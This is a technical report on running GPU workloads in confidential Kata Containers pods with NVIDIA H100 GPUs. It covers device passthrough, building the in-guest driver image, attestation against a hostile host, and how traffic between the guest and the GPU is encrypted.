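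KEP-4112 argues more generally that changing the virtual machine at every `CreateContainer` request would create a new way to attack it, because the guest's kernel would have to process information from an untrusted hypervisor about new hardware each time. A fixed set of devices limits this processing to the boot phase.

The cold-plug setting doesn't protect against a hostile host, because an administrator can edit the configuration file there. An attacker could still try to attach another device later, but it couldn't read the guest's private memory, because SEV-SNP and TDX restrict DMA from every ordinary device, regardless of when it is attached. Cold-plug mainly ensures that a genuine pod never depends on hardware that appears after attestation. As a result, the pod keeps the same GPUs for its whole life, and if one fails, Kubernetes has to start a new pod to get a replacement.

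### IOMMUFD and the "PCI BAR" warnings

QEMU can set up a device's DMA through two Linux interfaces. With the older one, QEMU opens one file, such as `/dev/vfio/71`, for each group of devices that the IOMMU can't separate from each other. The newer one, IOMMUFD, uses a file for each device, such as `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0`. According to QEMU's *IOMMUFD BACKEND usage with VFIO*, QEMU uses the older interface unless the command line links the device to an `iommufd` object. The last setting in Kata's command makes this link.

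At start-up, QEMU asks the kernel to add the guest's memory to the IOMMU's tables. QEMU also tries to add the GPU's own BARs, which appear in the guest's address space alongside its memory. The mapping call that QEMU uses works only for ordinary memory. A BAR region is on the device and has no system memory behind it, so the kernel rejects the request. QEMU then logs this warning:

```
warning: IOMMU_IOAS_MAP failed: Bad address, PCI BAR?
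```

A second line contains the details of the failed request. In NVIDIA's example, QEMU tried to map a 12 KiB region and received error -14, the Linux code for a bad address. NVIDIA expects both lines for each assigned GPU and notes that they don't affect how the GPU works. QEMU's documentation also states that the warning isn't a bug.

QEMU's source code produces the same message for every bad-address error from this call, because a BAR is the known cause. The question mark in the message is justified, since the message alone doesn't prove that a BAR was responsible. An administrator can safely ignore the warnings at start-up.

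The failed mapping does prevent peer-to-peer DMA over PCIe, in which one device reads or writes another device's BAR directly, without a copy in system memory. The IOMMU checks the addresses the first device uses, so its tables need an entry for the second device's BAR. QEMU couldn't create that entry, so the IOMMU blocks the transfer.

The lack of peer-to-peer DMA does not affect a pod whose only physical device is one GPU. It matters when a pod also has a physical network card. In an ordinary cluster, the card can read data directly from GPU memory, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Without peer-to-peer DMA, the data has to pass through system memory. GPUs in the same pod can still exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's separate connection between GPUs.

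The Linux kernel now has most of what it needs to remove this limit. Gunthorpe (2025), in *[GIT PULL] Please pull IOMMUFD subsystem changes*, describes a change that lets VFIO export a BAR as a DMABUF, a type of buffer that different parts of the kernel can share, and lets IOMMUFD map that buffer. QEMU would still have to use this method for BARs instead of the call that fails.

Evans (2026), in *[PATCH v4 05/10] vfio/pci*, proposes that the kernel use DMABUFs whenever a program such as QEMU maps a BAR into its own memory, partly to prepare for more peer-to-peer support. NVIDIA's reference architecture still lists peer-to-peer DMA as unsupported. Even with a working mapping, a confidential pod would need some way to protect data moving between the devices.

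### Giving the GPU to the right container

QEMU attaches the GPU to the virtual machine as a whole, but only one container requested it. A pod might contain a model server, which needs the GPU, and a log collector, which doesn't. The Kata agent inside the guest therefore has to know which container should receive the GPU.

The agent can't use the host's device path for this, because `/dev/vfio/devices/vfio0` doesn't identify the GPU inside the guest. The guest's driver also numbers the GPUs independently of the host. On a server with eight GPUs, a pod might receive the one that the host calls `vfio5`, but the guest would have a single GPU, numbered 0.

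The Kata runtime connects the two numbering systems with an annotation, a short piece of text that it adds to the container's specification. For `vfio5`, it would be:

```
"cdi.k8s.io/vfio5": "nvidia.com/gpu=0"
```

The runtime takes the annotation's key from the host's device path, and the value is the CDI name of the same GPU inside the guest. When the `CreateContainer` request for the model server arrives, the agent reads the annotation, looks up GPU 0 in the guest's CDI file, and adds the device files and libraries from that entry to the container. The log collector's request doesn't have this annotation, so its container starts without the GPU.

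When a pod has several GPUs, the index that the host runtime writes has to match the order in which the guest numbers them, because the runtime doesn't read the guest's CDI file. A mismatch wouldn't matter if one container used all the GPUs, but if two containers had four each, one could receive a GPU that the kubelet had reserved for the other.

### Dynamic Resource Allocation

Device plugins let a pod request a number of GPUs but not describe them. Kubernetes' *Spotlight on WG Device Management* (2026) criticises this model because a user can't specify how the GPUs should connect to each other, or whether pods can share or partition them. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA) is its intended replacement. With DRA, a driver publishes each device with attributes such as its model and memory. The user describes the required device in a claim, and the scheduler selects a specific one before the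 pod reaches the node. According to CNCF's *Does Kubernetes DRA replace HAMi* (2026), DRA became generally available in Kubernetes 1.34 and was first on by default in 1.35.

In 2026, NVIDIA announced that it was donating its DRA driver for GPUs to the Kubernetes community. Version 0.5.0 of the driver, from July 2026, can also allocate GPUs for passthrough. Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* explains how to set this up for KubeVirt, but the features it needs are in alpha and off by default. KubeVirt's *Assigning GPUs with Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA)* describes KubeVirt's own support as beta in version 1.9.0. KubeVirt doesn't support IOMMUFD yet, so it has to use the older VFIO interface. NVIDIA's driver has another setting that prefers IOMMUFD and provides the same kind of device path that Kata uses.

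NVIDIA's reference architecture for Kata still uses the sandbox device plugin. In his 2025 talk, Kaiser listed DRA among the building blocks of NVIDIA's Kata stack, so a later move to DRA seems likely. Part of the interface for that move already exists. When a further kubelet feature is turned on, the Pod Resources API also reports GPUs allocated through DRA, by their complete CDI names. Kata could therefore find a GPU with the same `Get` call it uses now.

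DRA would bring limited benefit to confidential pods at first. They can use only whole GPUs, so DRA's support for shared and partitioned devices doesn't help them. Administrators can already let pods request a particular GPU model by giving each model its own resource name. DRA would be more useful for pods that need several devices in particular positions, such as a GPU and the network card closest to it. It wouldn't make the allocation more trustworthy, because the scheduler and the DRA driver also run outside the guest.

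### What a hostile host can change

An attacker who controls the host can falsify the kubelet's response, edit the CDI file, change the QEMU command or alter the annotations. The CPU's launch measurement doesn't identify the GPU that QEMU attached, so other checks have to catch these changes.

| What the host does | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Attaches no GPU | A release policy that requires GPU evidence |
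| Attaches an imitation GPU | The GPU's signed evidence |
| Attaches a genuine GPU of another model | A release policy that names the required model |
| Moves the GPU to another pod | The loss of the encrypted session with the first guest |
| Assigns the GPU to the wrong container | The Kata agent's policy |

The host can also attach a different GPU of the same model in the same confidential mode. No check detects this, but it does no harm because the guest collects evidence from the GPU attached to it, and attestation doesn't use the ID `vfio0` in the kubelet's records.

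If the host withholds the GPU, the result depends on the owner's policy. According to NVIDIA's early-access guide, the guest's software detects which CPU and GPU TEEs are in use and collects evidence from those. A guest without a GPU would therefore send evidence only about the CPU. If the policy doesn't require GPU evidence, this guest could receive the model key. The host still couldn't read the key, since it would be in encrypted memory, but the model would run slowly on the CPU or fail to start. Red Hat's default policy requires both CPU and GPU results, which prevents the key's release to such a guest.

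QEMU can present another device to the guest with the PCI IDs of an H100, using the settings `x-pci-vendor-id` and `x-pci-device-id`. Checking a device against NVRC's list of supported GPU models can therefore catch accidental mismatches, but not a deliberate imitation. The imitation fails at attestation because it can't sign its evidence with a genuine NVIDIA key.

A dishonest provider could also charge for an H200 and attach an H100. Red Hat's default GPU policy requires no reference values from the owner and leaves the checks to NVIDIA's attestation service, so a genuine H100 with valid firmware would probably pass. The data would remain protected, but an owner who has paid for a particular model should add that model to the policy.

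If the host removes a GPU from a running pod, the program fails, as it does after a reset, and the owner loses the unfinished work. The next pod to use the GPU has to set up its own encrypted session with it and pass its own attestation.

Of these inputs, only the annotations affect the separation of containers within a pod. The Kata agent can check them against its policy when it receives a `CreateContainer` request, and genpolicy, Kata's tool for generating policies, supports GPU passthrough. The policy's author can't know in advance whether the pod will get `vfio0` or `vfio5`, so the policy can at most restrict which containers receive a GPU and how many. This matters if one container comes from another company, as a log collector might. Without that restriction, the host could add the annotation to the log collector as well as to the container running the model. Only the GPU driver's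 separation of processes would then stop the log collector from accessing the model in GPU memory.

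## The NVIDIA driver inside the guest

When the pod VM starts, the GPU appears on its virtual PCIe bus, but programs can't use it without an NVIDIA driver. The driver consists of kernel modules, which control the hardware with full kernel privileges, and user-space libraries such as `libcuda.so`, which turn a program's CUDA calls into requests to those modules. In a confidential pod, the guest image includes both parts, and the host has neither.

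### Why the driver can't run on the host

When a program copies model weights to the GPU, it gives the driver the address of the unencrypted weights in its own memory. In CC mode, the driver encrypts them with keys from its SPDM session with the GPU before they enter the staging buffer. If the driver ran on the host, the guest would have to give it unencrypted weights, and anyone with root access to the host could read both the weights and the session keys.

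Red Hat lists secure communication between the CPU's TEE and the GPU as one condition for including the GPU in the trust boundary. The host can safely set the GPU's mode, but it can't take part in encrypting the traffic, because it would then see the unencrypted data.

Even inside the guest, a modified driver could copy a user's prompts into shared memory, where the host can read them. The workload's owner therefore also needs proof of which driver the guest runs.

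### Three places for the driver

Kata builds the NVIDIA driver into the guest image, although a pod VM could also install it after boot. Administrators usually install the driver on a virtual machine with a GPU after its first boot, as they would on a physical server. For confidential virtual machines without Kubernetes, NVIDIA describes an Ubuntu 24.04 guest and leaves hardening the image to the model provider.

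| | Driver on the host | Driver installed in the running guest | Driver built into the guest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the program's data | The host's administrators | Only software in the guest | Only software in the guest |
| Whom the owner has to trust | The host | The image's builder and the source of the driver packages | The image's builder |
| Launch measurement | Doesn't cover the driver | Covers the guest before the installation | Covers the driver |
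| Work at each pod start | None, as the driver is already running | Download, install and load | Load |
| Updating the driver | Once per node | Change the package version | New image and new reference values |

Installing the driver at run time is the most flexible choice, but it weakens attestation. The launch measurement is complete before the guest downloads anything, so two guests with the same measurement could run different drivers. The image could contain a hash of the one package it accepts, but then a driver update would again change the measurement. TDX guests can record later events in extra measurement registers, which a verifier would have to interpret, but SEV-SNP has no such registers of its own.

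Installation also takes time. A conventional virtual machine installs its driver once and keeps it for years, but a pod VM would have to repeat the installation for every pod. The guest would need a package manager, a network connection before attestation, and either a compiler or modules precompiled for its kernel, all of which would increase its attack surface.

### How Kata builds the image

A pod VM boots from two files on the host, a standard Kata kernel and NVIDIA's root filesystem. Kata Containers can package the root filesystem as an initial RAM disk (initrd), which the guest holds entirely in memory, or as a disk image, whose blocks the guest reads as needed. Two scripts, `nvidia_chroot.sh` and `nvidia_rootfs.sh`, contain most of the build recipe.

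In the first stage, the scripts assemble a full Ubuntu system in a directory on the build machine. They install NVIDIA's packages there, compile the driver's kernel modules against the current Kata kernel, and sign them. The modules have to match the kernel because Linux's internal interfaces can change between versions.

In the second stage, which the developers call a chiselled build, the scripts copy only the necessary files into a new, empty directory. Most of Ubuntu stays behind, including its package manager, so the result is "distroless". It contains:

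- NVRC, the init program
- NVIDIA's kernel modules, user-space libraries and command-line tools
- the Kata agent
- three programs from the Confidential Containers project: the attestation agent, the Confidential Data Hub (which receives secrets and decrypts images) and a small local server through which containers can reach them
- a "pause" container, which the guest needs when it downloads images itself
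- BusyBox, a compact collection of basic Unix tools and libraries
- supporting files, including a list of the GPU models that NVRC supports

The CUDA toolkit isn't on this list because each container image includes its own. The build variable `NVIDIA_GPU_STACK` sets the driver version and can add optional parts, such as monitoring software or NVSwitch support.

A design document in NVRC's repository, *Micro VM Guest Execution Environment for Confidential Containers*, explains how the build protects the modules. The Kata kernel loads only modules with a valid signature. Each build generates a new random key pair, signs the modules and then discards the private key, so nobody, including Kata's developers, can sign another module for that kernel. The build also compresses programs and libraries with UPX, which makes the root filesystem 30–50% smaller. Each program unpacks itself in memory when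 it starts.

Leaving out so much of Ubuntu makes an attack from inside a container harder. An attacker who escapes into the guest finds no compiler, no package manager and no programs that grant their user extra rights. According to the design document, there is also no shell, but BusyBox normally includes one, so its absence may depend on how the developers configured BusyBox. The small image offers less protection against a flaw in the model server, since that program already has access to the model.

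The Ubuntu base is a drawback for Red Hat, whose customers run its own Linux distribution. Red Hat's development ticket *kata containers rpm* proposes building a separate initrd for TDX from NVIDIA's packages for Red Hat Enterprise Linux, because Kata's scripts install the Ubuntu versions. A guest built that way would have different measurements from the Ubuntu guest, even with the same driver version.

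### How the measurement covers the driver

With an initrd, the hypervisor loads the whole root filesystem, including the driver, into the guest's memory before boot, and the launch measurement includes the filesystem's hash. Changing one byte of a driver module therefore changes the measurement. However, the root filesystem then takes up encrypted memory.

A disk image saves that memory but stays under the host's control while the guest runs. The host could give the guest the correct driver at first and replace a block later. The Linux feature dm-verity prevents this with a tree of hashes (a Merkle tree).

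For example, a 1 GiB disk image has 262,144 blocks of 4 KiB, and dm-verity computes a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each. A block holds 128 hashes, so these hashes fill 2,048 blocks. The hashes of those blocks fill 16 more, and the hashes of those 16 fit into a single block at the top. The hash of the top block is the root hash. The hash tree adds about 8 MiB to the image, and the root hash depends on every bit of the image.

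Kata puts the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the platform measures along with the kernel. When the guest reads a block from the disk, its kernel hashes the block and checks the result against the hash tree, so the guest doesn't have to hash the whole image at boot. If the host has changed the block, the check fails and the kernel returns an error instead of the data.

NVIDIA's early-access version used an initrd. Version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture specifies a hardened guest kernel, 6.18.5, with dm-verity. The design document also proposes integrity checks for individual files, a watchdog for the running kernel and a published inventory of every file in the image. Owners shouldn't rely on these three features yet, because the document links them to numbered issues, while it marks finished parts such as module signing as done.

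Red Hat (2025) describes using signatures to control what boots in ordinary confidential virtual machines. The kernel, the initial filesystem and the command line form one signed file, and the firmware starts only files signed by a trusted party. An update with a valid signature boots without changing that rule, but an old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature. A measurement identifies one exact version, which gives the owner tighter control but makes updates harder.

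Measuring the command line also protects NVRC's settings, because NVRC has no configuration files and takes all its options from the command line. For example, `nvrc.smi.pl=300` limits the GPU to 300 watts. If the host changes this option, the guest's measurement changes. The same happens when an honest operator changes it, so the owner needs a reference value for each combination of settings in use.

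A correct measurement proves only that the guest started from a particular image. The owner still has to trust the people who built that image, and much of NVIDIA's user-space software is available only in compiled form. NVIDIA does publish the source code for NVRC, along with signed records of how it built each release.

### From the first process to the Kata agent

The first process on a Linux system is the init program, which starts all the others. Ubuntu uses systemd, which is large and includes many services. NVIDIA's *NVRC* describes a much smaller replacement written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. NVRC has seven direct dependencies and loads no shared libraries at run time.

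1. The guest's kernel boots, mounts the root filesystem and starts NVRC.
2. NVRC sets itself to power off the virtual machine if it crashes.
3. NVRC mounts the kernel's special filesystems, such as `/proc` and `/dev`, starts logging and reads its options from the kernel's command line.
4. NVRC scans the PCI bus for NVIDIA GPUs.
5. NVRC loads the driver's kernel modules and waits until they have initialised.
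6. NVRC creates the device files, such as `/dev/nvidia0`, through which programs reach the driver.
7. NVRC initialises the GPU with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's management tool, applies any clock or power limits, and starts background services.
8. NVRC writes the guest's CDI file.
9. NVRC makes the root filesystem read-only and turns off the loading of kernel modules.
10. NVRC starts the Kata agent and keeps running as the init program.

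NVRC must load the driver and then disable kernel module loading before any container starts. Linux can't turn module loading back on without a reboot, so an attacker who takes over a container and gains root in the guest still can't load a malicious module, even one with a valid signature.

The background service `nvidia-persistenced` keeps the driver's connection to the GPU open. The driver normally shuts the GPU down when no program is using it. NVIDIA's operations guide (2025) warns that in CC mode this shutdown destroys the session keys, and that the GPU accepts a new session only after a reset that erases its data. Without the service, a model server that crashed and restarted inside the same pod could be unable to use the GPU, even though the hardware was fine.

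NVIDIA and Kata document the option `nvrc.smi.srs` differently. In its description of NVRC, NVIDIA describes the option as a randomisation seed for GPU memory, while Kata's documentation describes it as putting the GPU into its ready state in pods that start without attestation. Kata's explanation is more plausible, because NVRC passes the value to `nvidia-smi`, where `srs` sets the ready state. An administrator who followed NVIDIA's description could let the GPU accept work before anyone had checked the GPU.

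### Powering off after a failure

If any of these steps fails, NVRC powers off the whole virtual machine rather than trying to repair the fault or continue with a partly configured GPU. According to NVIDIA, typical causes are missing driver files, invalid kernel options and background services that don't start. The design document says NVRC also checks the confidential mode of every GPU and stops if one is wrong.

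Powering off when a step fails keeps the guest from running in an unplanned state. NVRC hardens the guest only after setting up the GPU, so a guest that skipped a failed step might start containers while its kernel still accepted new modules. Powering off also makes NVRC easier to audit, because recovery code would have to handle many rare combinations of faults, and an auditor would have to check all of them for ways to leak a secret.

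NVIDIA also argues that these virtual machines live only for seconds or minutes, so a restart is quicker than a repair. This argument fits short computations better than model servers, which can run for weeks. But most of NVRC's work happens before the pod has received any data, when little is lost by restarting.

NVIDIA relies on Kubernetes to restart the pod. This works for a temporary fault but probably not for a defective GPU, because the GPU stays reserved for the pod until someone deletes the pod.

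The rule makes faults harder to diagnose, because the guest disappears and NVRC's logging is off by default. An administrator can turn logging on with `nvrc.log=debug`, but this option is on the measured command line, so a guest started with it fails attestation unless the owner has approved the setting. An administrator can still use the log to find a driver fault, because the driver starts before the pod requests any secrets.

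### How an unmodified CUDA image gets the driver

A CUDA program in a container needs the driver's device files and a copy of `libcuda.so` that matches the driver's kernel modules. Image authors can't know which driver version their image will run with, so CUDA images normally leave this library out. On an ordinary node, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds it from the host when the container starts, while in a pod VM the Kata agent adds it from the guest.

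The agent finds the necessary files in the guest's CDI file. NVRC creates this file with the command `nvidia-ctk cdi generate`, which comes from the same Container Toolkit. A simplified entry for one GPU would look like this:

```yaml
kind: nvidia.com/gpu
devices:
- name: "0"
  containerEdits:
    deviceNodes:
    - path: /dev/nvidia0
    - path: /dev/nvidiactl
    - path: /dev/nvidia-uvm
    mounts:
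    - hostPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.1
      containerPath: /usr/lib/x86_64-linux-gnu/libcuda.so.1
```

In CDI, `hostPath` is a path on the system outside the container. Here that system is the guest, so the path leads to the measured root filesystem, not the physical server. `/dev/nvidia0` is the GPU, `/dev/nvidiactl` controls the driver as a whole, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` manages memory that the CPU and GPU share.

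After the agent uses the mapping annotation to find the right entry, it copies the entry's `containerEdits` into the container's specification, alongside the settings from Kubernetes. It then starts the container with the extra device files, libraries and environment variables.

A program in the container calls the CUDA runtime library from the container's image. That library calls `libcuda.so`, which the agent has added from the guest. `libcuda.so` opens the device files and passes requests to the kernel modules, which operate the GPU. The program finds the same files in the same places as on an ordinary node.

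Kata Containers demonstrates this with a standard sample image from NVIDIA's registry, which contains CUDA 12.5 and Ubuntu 22.04. Its program copies two lists of 50,000 numbers to the GPU, adds them there, copies the result back and prints "Test PASSED". An ordinary GPU pod would use the same image with a different pod definition. Kata's developers run this test automatically, along with a larger one that deploys NVIDIA's software for serving AI models.

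Some CUDA functions don't work in CC mode, so NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* goes too far when it promises that applications don't need rewriting. The promise holds for the container image but not for all the code in it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list 11 of its own CUDA sample programs that are expected to fail, most of which process images or use textures.

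In CC mode, a program can't register its existing memory with CUDA for faster transfers, exchange data with graphics interfaces such as OpenGL, or copy directly between system memory and CUDA arrays. NVIDIA's image-processing library, NPP, may also fail. According to NVIDIA, the function `cudaEventElapsedTime`, which many benchmarks use, gives inaccurate results, so a benchmark can finish without an error and still report the wrong speed. The owner should therefore test the actual model server in this mode before relying on it.

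### What a driver update involves

On an ordinary node, an administrator updates the driver once, and every container that starts afterwards uses the new version. In a Kata pod VM, the driver is part of a measured, read-only image, so updating it requires building a new image. The developers can't add a new module to the old image because they have discarded the key that signed its modules. Each build of the kernel or the root filesystem creates a new key, so a driver update can also change the kernel.

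The cluster operator and the workload owner then have to coordinate. The operator installs the new image on the nodes with kata-deploy, and the owner adds the image's measurements to the reference values in Trustee. If the operator goes first, new pods start but receive no secrets. The owner can avoid this by accepting both versions until no node uses the old image, then removing the old values.

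Pods that are already running keep the old driver until they restart, so the operator has to replace every affected pod after a security fix. But once the owner has removed the old reference values, a dishonest operator can't obtain the model key by starting a guest with the old, vulnerable driver.

These updates could be frequent. NVIDIA's reference architecture uses Kata 3.29 in version 1.0.0 and Kata 3.31 in the draft for version 1.1.0, and Kata publishes releases monthly. NVIDIA's drivers follow a separate schedule. The August 2025 release for confidential computing used driver 580.65.06. NVIDIA's *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026) describes a data-centre driver released on 3 August 2026. A new driver reaches confidential pods only when a guest image includes it. The owner also has to check the driver against NVIDIA's compatibility matrix, which lists the supported combinations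 of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode.

The guest has its own kernel and user-space software, so changes to the host are much less likely to break a workload, according to Superuser's report on Kaiser's talk. An operator can install a new host kernel without recompiling the NVIDIA driver, and two pods on the same server can use different driver versions if their runtime classes point to different images.

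### Matching CUDA to the driver

NVIDIA pairs each CUDA release with a driver version. For example, it paired CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, with driver 580.65.06. On ordinary systems, three kinds of compatibility allow other pairings, but CC mode officially supports only one of them.

| Kind of compatibility | Example | In CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Backward | A CUDA 12.5 program on a driver for CUDA 13.0 | Supported |
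| Minor-version | A CUDA 13.1 program on a driver for CUDA 13.0 | Unsupported |
| Forward | A CUDA 13.0 program on a driver for CUDA 12 | Unsupported |

Forward compatibility normally works through the `cuda-compat` package, which, according to NVIDIA's *Forward Compatibility*, lets programs built with a newer CUDA toolkit run on a system with an older driver from a different major release. The package contains the user-space part of the newer driver, which works with the older kernel modules. A user can add it to a container image without asking the server's administrator to change anything.

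In August 2025, NVIDIA listed both forward and minor-version compatibility as unsupported in confidential mode but added that a future release might enable them. Its operations guide, published later that year, still lists both as unsupported and mentions no plan to add them. NVIDIA gives no reason. Some programs may work anyway, but an operator who depends on them can't expect NVIDIA's help when they fail.

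A container image should therefore use a CUDA version no newer than the one paired with the guest's driver. On ordinary nodes, the GPU Operator's GPU Feature Discovery component labels each node with its driver and CUDA versions. Passthrough nodes don't run this component, so image builders have to look up the version in the guest image's build or release information.

If a model server needs a newer CUDA version than the driver supports, the user can't fix this inside the container. The operator has to install a guest image with a newer driver, and the owner has to approve the image's measurements before the pod can receive its model key.

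## Encrypted traffic between the guest and the GPU

When NVRC loads the driver, the GPU is already in CC mode but doesn't share any keys with the guest yet. All data between them crosses shared memory and a PCIe bus, and the host can read and alter both. Before the GPU can safely accept data, it has to start trusted firmware, agree on keys with the driver and block the host from accessing its memory.

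NVIDIA has published only an outline of how the H100 encrypts its traffic with the guest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a paper for the MLSys conference in 2026. They passed one H100 to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server with SEV-SNP, added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepted library calls from the closed parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They didn't use Kata, but a Kata guest relies on the same driver mechanisms.

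### The GPU's secure boot

Besides the cores that run CUDA programs, an H100 contains several small processors with their own firmware. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that loads after it. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. A third, SEC2, verifies and decrypts incoming data and erases memory.

1. After a reset, the FSP's read-only boot code checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. On some boards, a separate security chip checks it as well.
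2. The guest's driver takes two firmware images for the GSP from its own package and copies them into shared memory.
3. The driver sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with its hash and signature.
4. The FSP copies the first image, checks the signature and lets the GSP run it.
5. The first image, now running, reserves GPU memory, copies the second and larger image there, checks it and starts it.
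6. The GSP starts SEC2. An NVIDIA engineer gave this order on the company's forum, but the details are not public.

The host can alter both images while they are in shared memory, but an altered image fails the signature check. The GPU copies each image before checking it, so the host can't swap in another one after the check. An outdated image would still pass, so the workload's owner also needs the GPU's evidence, which identifies the firmware versions.

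### The SPDM session and its keys

The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret through SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this step as a Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

In the simplest form of that exchange, both sides use the same public number g and do their arithmetic modulo a large prime. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, and the GPU picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both get gᵃᵇ. The host relays gᵃ and gᵇ but can't feasibly compute gᵃᵇ from them. The host could still try to run a separate exchange with each side, so the GPU also has to prove its identity with a key that NVIDIA has certified.

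The driver and the GPU then derive 44 keys from the shared secret.

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), small memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and a signing key each for programs, for the kernel driver and for erasing memory |
| Copy engines | 32 | Four keys for each of eight engines: one per direction for programs, and one per direction for the kernel driver |

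A copy engine is the part of the GPU that moves data by DMA. The H100 has eight logical copy engines for encrypted transfers. Transfers to the GPU use different keys from transfers back, even on the same engine.

Programs and the kernel driver use separate keys, which limits the damage from a compromised container. `libcuda.so` runs inside the program's own process and has to ask the kernel driver for keys. Gu and colleagues saw it receive only the keys meant for programs. An attacker who takes over the model server could therefore use those keys to read only traffic they could already see, and couldn't forge the kernel driver's commands to the GPU.

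SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but not encrypt it, so it has no key for sending data back to the guest. Its messages to the driver are therefore unprotected.

### Protected memory and blocked registers

In CC mode, the H100 divides its memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. Code and data go into the protected region, which the host can't read through the GPU's BARs. Once a compute engine has accessed protected memory, the GPU blocks its access to anything outside that region, so a malicious CUDA program can't write secrets directly into memory shared with the host. Copy engines can move data out, but their hardware encrypts it first.

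The GPU also has to restrict the host's access to its control registers, since many of them affect how the GPU handles memory. A firewall that NVIDIA calls the BAR0 decoupler hides most of them and leaves a few visible so that the host can manage the GPU. To count the visible registers, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, first with CC mode off and then with it on. Each pass took about 4.2 million reads.

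| Result of the read | CC mode off | CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields with readable values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 reveals something about a workload. The researchers ask NVIDIA to explain what the remaining fields do and why the host needs them. Their scan only read registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can still write to.

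A server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to monitor and repair the server remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in CC mode gives this controller only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware interface for debugging chips.

### Unencrypted GPU memory and physical attackers

The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so model weights and prompts are in plaintext there. The firewall protects them only from software and other devices. The CPU does encrypt a confidential guest's memory, because system memory modules are separate parts that an attacker could remove or tap.

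NVIDIA assumes that an attacker can't tap the H100's memory in the same way. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, and the connections between them are dense and covered by protective layers. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections while the GPU kept running. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and both they and NVIDIA leave such attacks out of scope.

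NVIDIA excludes most physical attacks on the server as a whole, but simpler physical attacks on the GPU are in scope. For example, an attacker could insert a bus analyser between the GPU and its PCIe slot and record the traffic, but would see the data only in encrypted form.

The RTX Pro 6000 needs a different design because its memory chips are outside the GPU's package. NVIDIA says in its August 2025 release notes that this GPU encrypts traffic between itself and its external memory. Supported GPUs may therefore differ in how they protect their memory from people with physical access to the server.

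### A block of model weights on its way to the GPU

After a model server receives its key and decrypts the model, the weights are in the guest's private memory. The server then copies them to the GPU one block at a time.

1. The server calls `cudaMemcpy` with the address of a block of weights and a destination in GPU memory.
2. `libcuda.so` encrypts the block with a copy engine's key for transfers to the GPU. This produces ciphertext and an authentication tag, a short value that depends on both the key and the ciphertext.
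3. `libcuda.so` places the ciphertext and the tag in the staging buffer.
4. The copy engine reads them by DMA across the PCIe bus.
5. The copy engine computes the tag from the ciphertext and compares it with the one it received.
6. If the tags match, the copy engine decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into protected GPU memory.

Results return the same way in reverse. The copy engine encrypts them with the key for that direction, and `libcuda.so` decrypts them in private memory.

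The source code of `libcuda.so` is not public, so researchers can confirm only some of these steps. Gu and colleagues saw it obtain copy-engine keys and call the OpenSSL encryption library. They describe the rest of the route as informed speculation, but it agrees with the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, who say the GPU's DMA engines fetch encrypted and signed data from shared memory and decrypt it inside the protected region.

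The guest and the GPU encrypt their traffic using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. AES-GCM combines the key with an initialisation vector (IV), a number that changes with every message, to produce a stream of pseudorandom bits, which it then combines with the data. Because the IV changes, identical blocks of weights produce different ciphertexts, so the host can't tell that the blocks match.

If the host changes even one bit in the staging buffer, the tags don't match and the transfer fails. Resending a valid block later also fails. The guest and the GPU each track the IV with their own counter, which they advance after each message, so the copy engine would check the old block against a new IV and reject it. The host can still delay or drop blocks, which stops the program but doesn't reveal its data.

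In the guest, the CPU has to do all this encryption in software. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later, which encrypts faster on processors with AVX-512, a set of instructions for working on many values at once. Since `libcuda.so` runs inside the container, it probably uses the container image's copy of OpenSSL, which the image's author may have to update even if the guest image is current. A language model spends most of its time computing on weights already on the GPU, so the overall slowdown can be small. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on the H100.

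### Getting commands to the GPU

Commands are harder to protect than data. The GPU can't fetch them from the guest's private memory, and the driver can't write them into the GPU's protected memory. Encryption alone doesn't solve this. A copy engine decrypts only when a command instructs it to, so the first command has to reach the GPU by another route.

Gu and colleagues traced how the driver handles this for Unified Virtual Memory, the CUDA feature that automatically moves data between system and GPU memory.

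1. The driver writes the first commands into shared memory unencrypted and signs them with a SEC2 key. They contain no secrets, so the host may read them.
2. SEC2 checks the signature and sets up 16 launch channels in protected GPU memory, each with a companion channel. A channel is a queue of commands.
3. When the driver has real work for the GPU, it encrypts the commands and a short launch program, and places both in the staging buffer.
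4. A launch channel runs a fixed command that decrypts the launch program into protected memory.
5. The launch program decrypts the real commands and starts them on a copy engine.
6. The companion channel resets the launch channel for the next piece of work.

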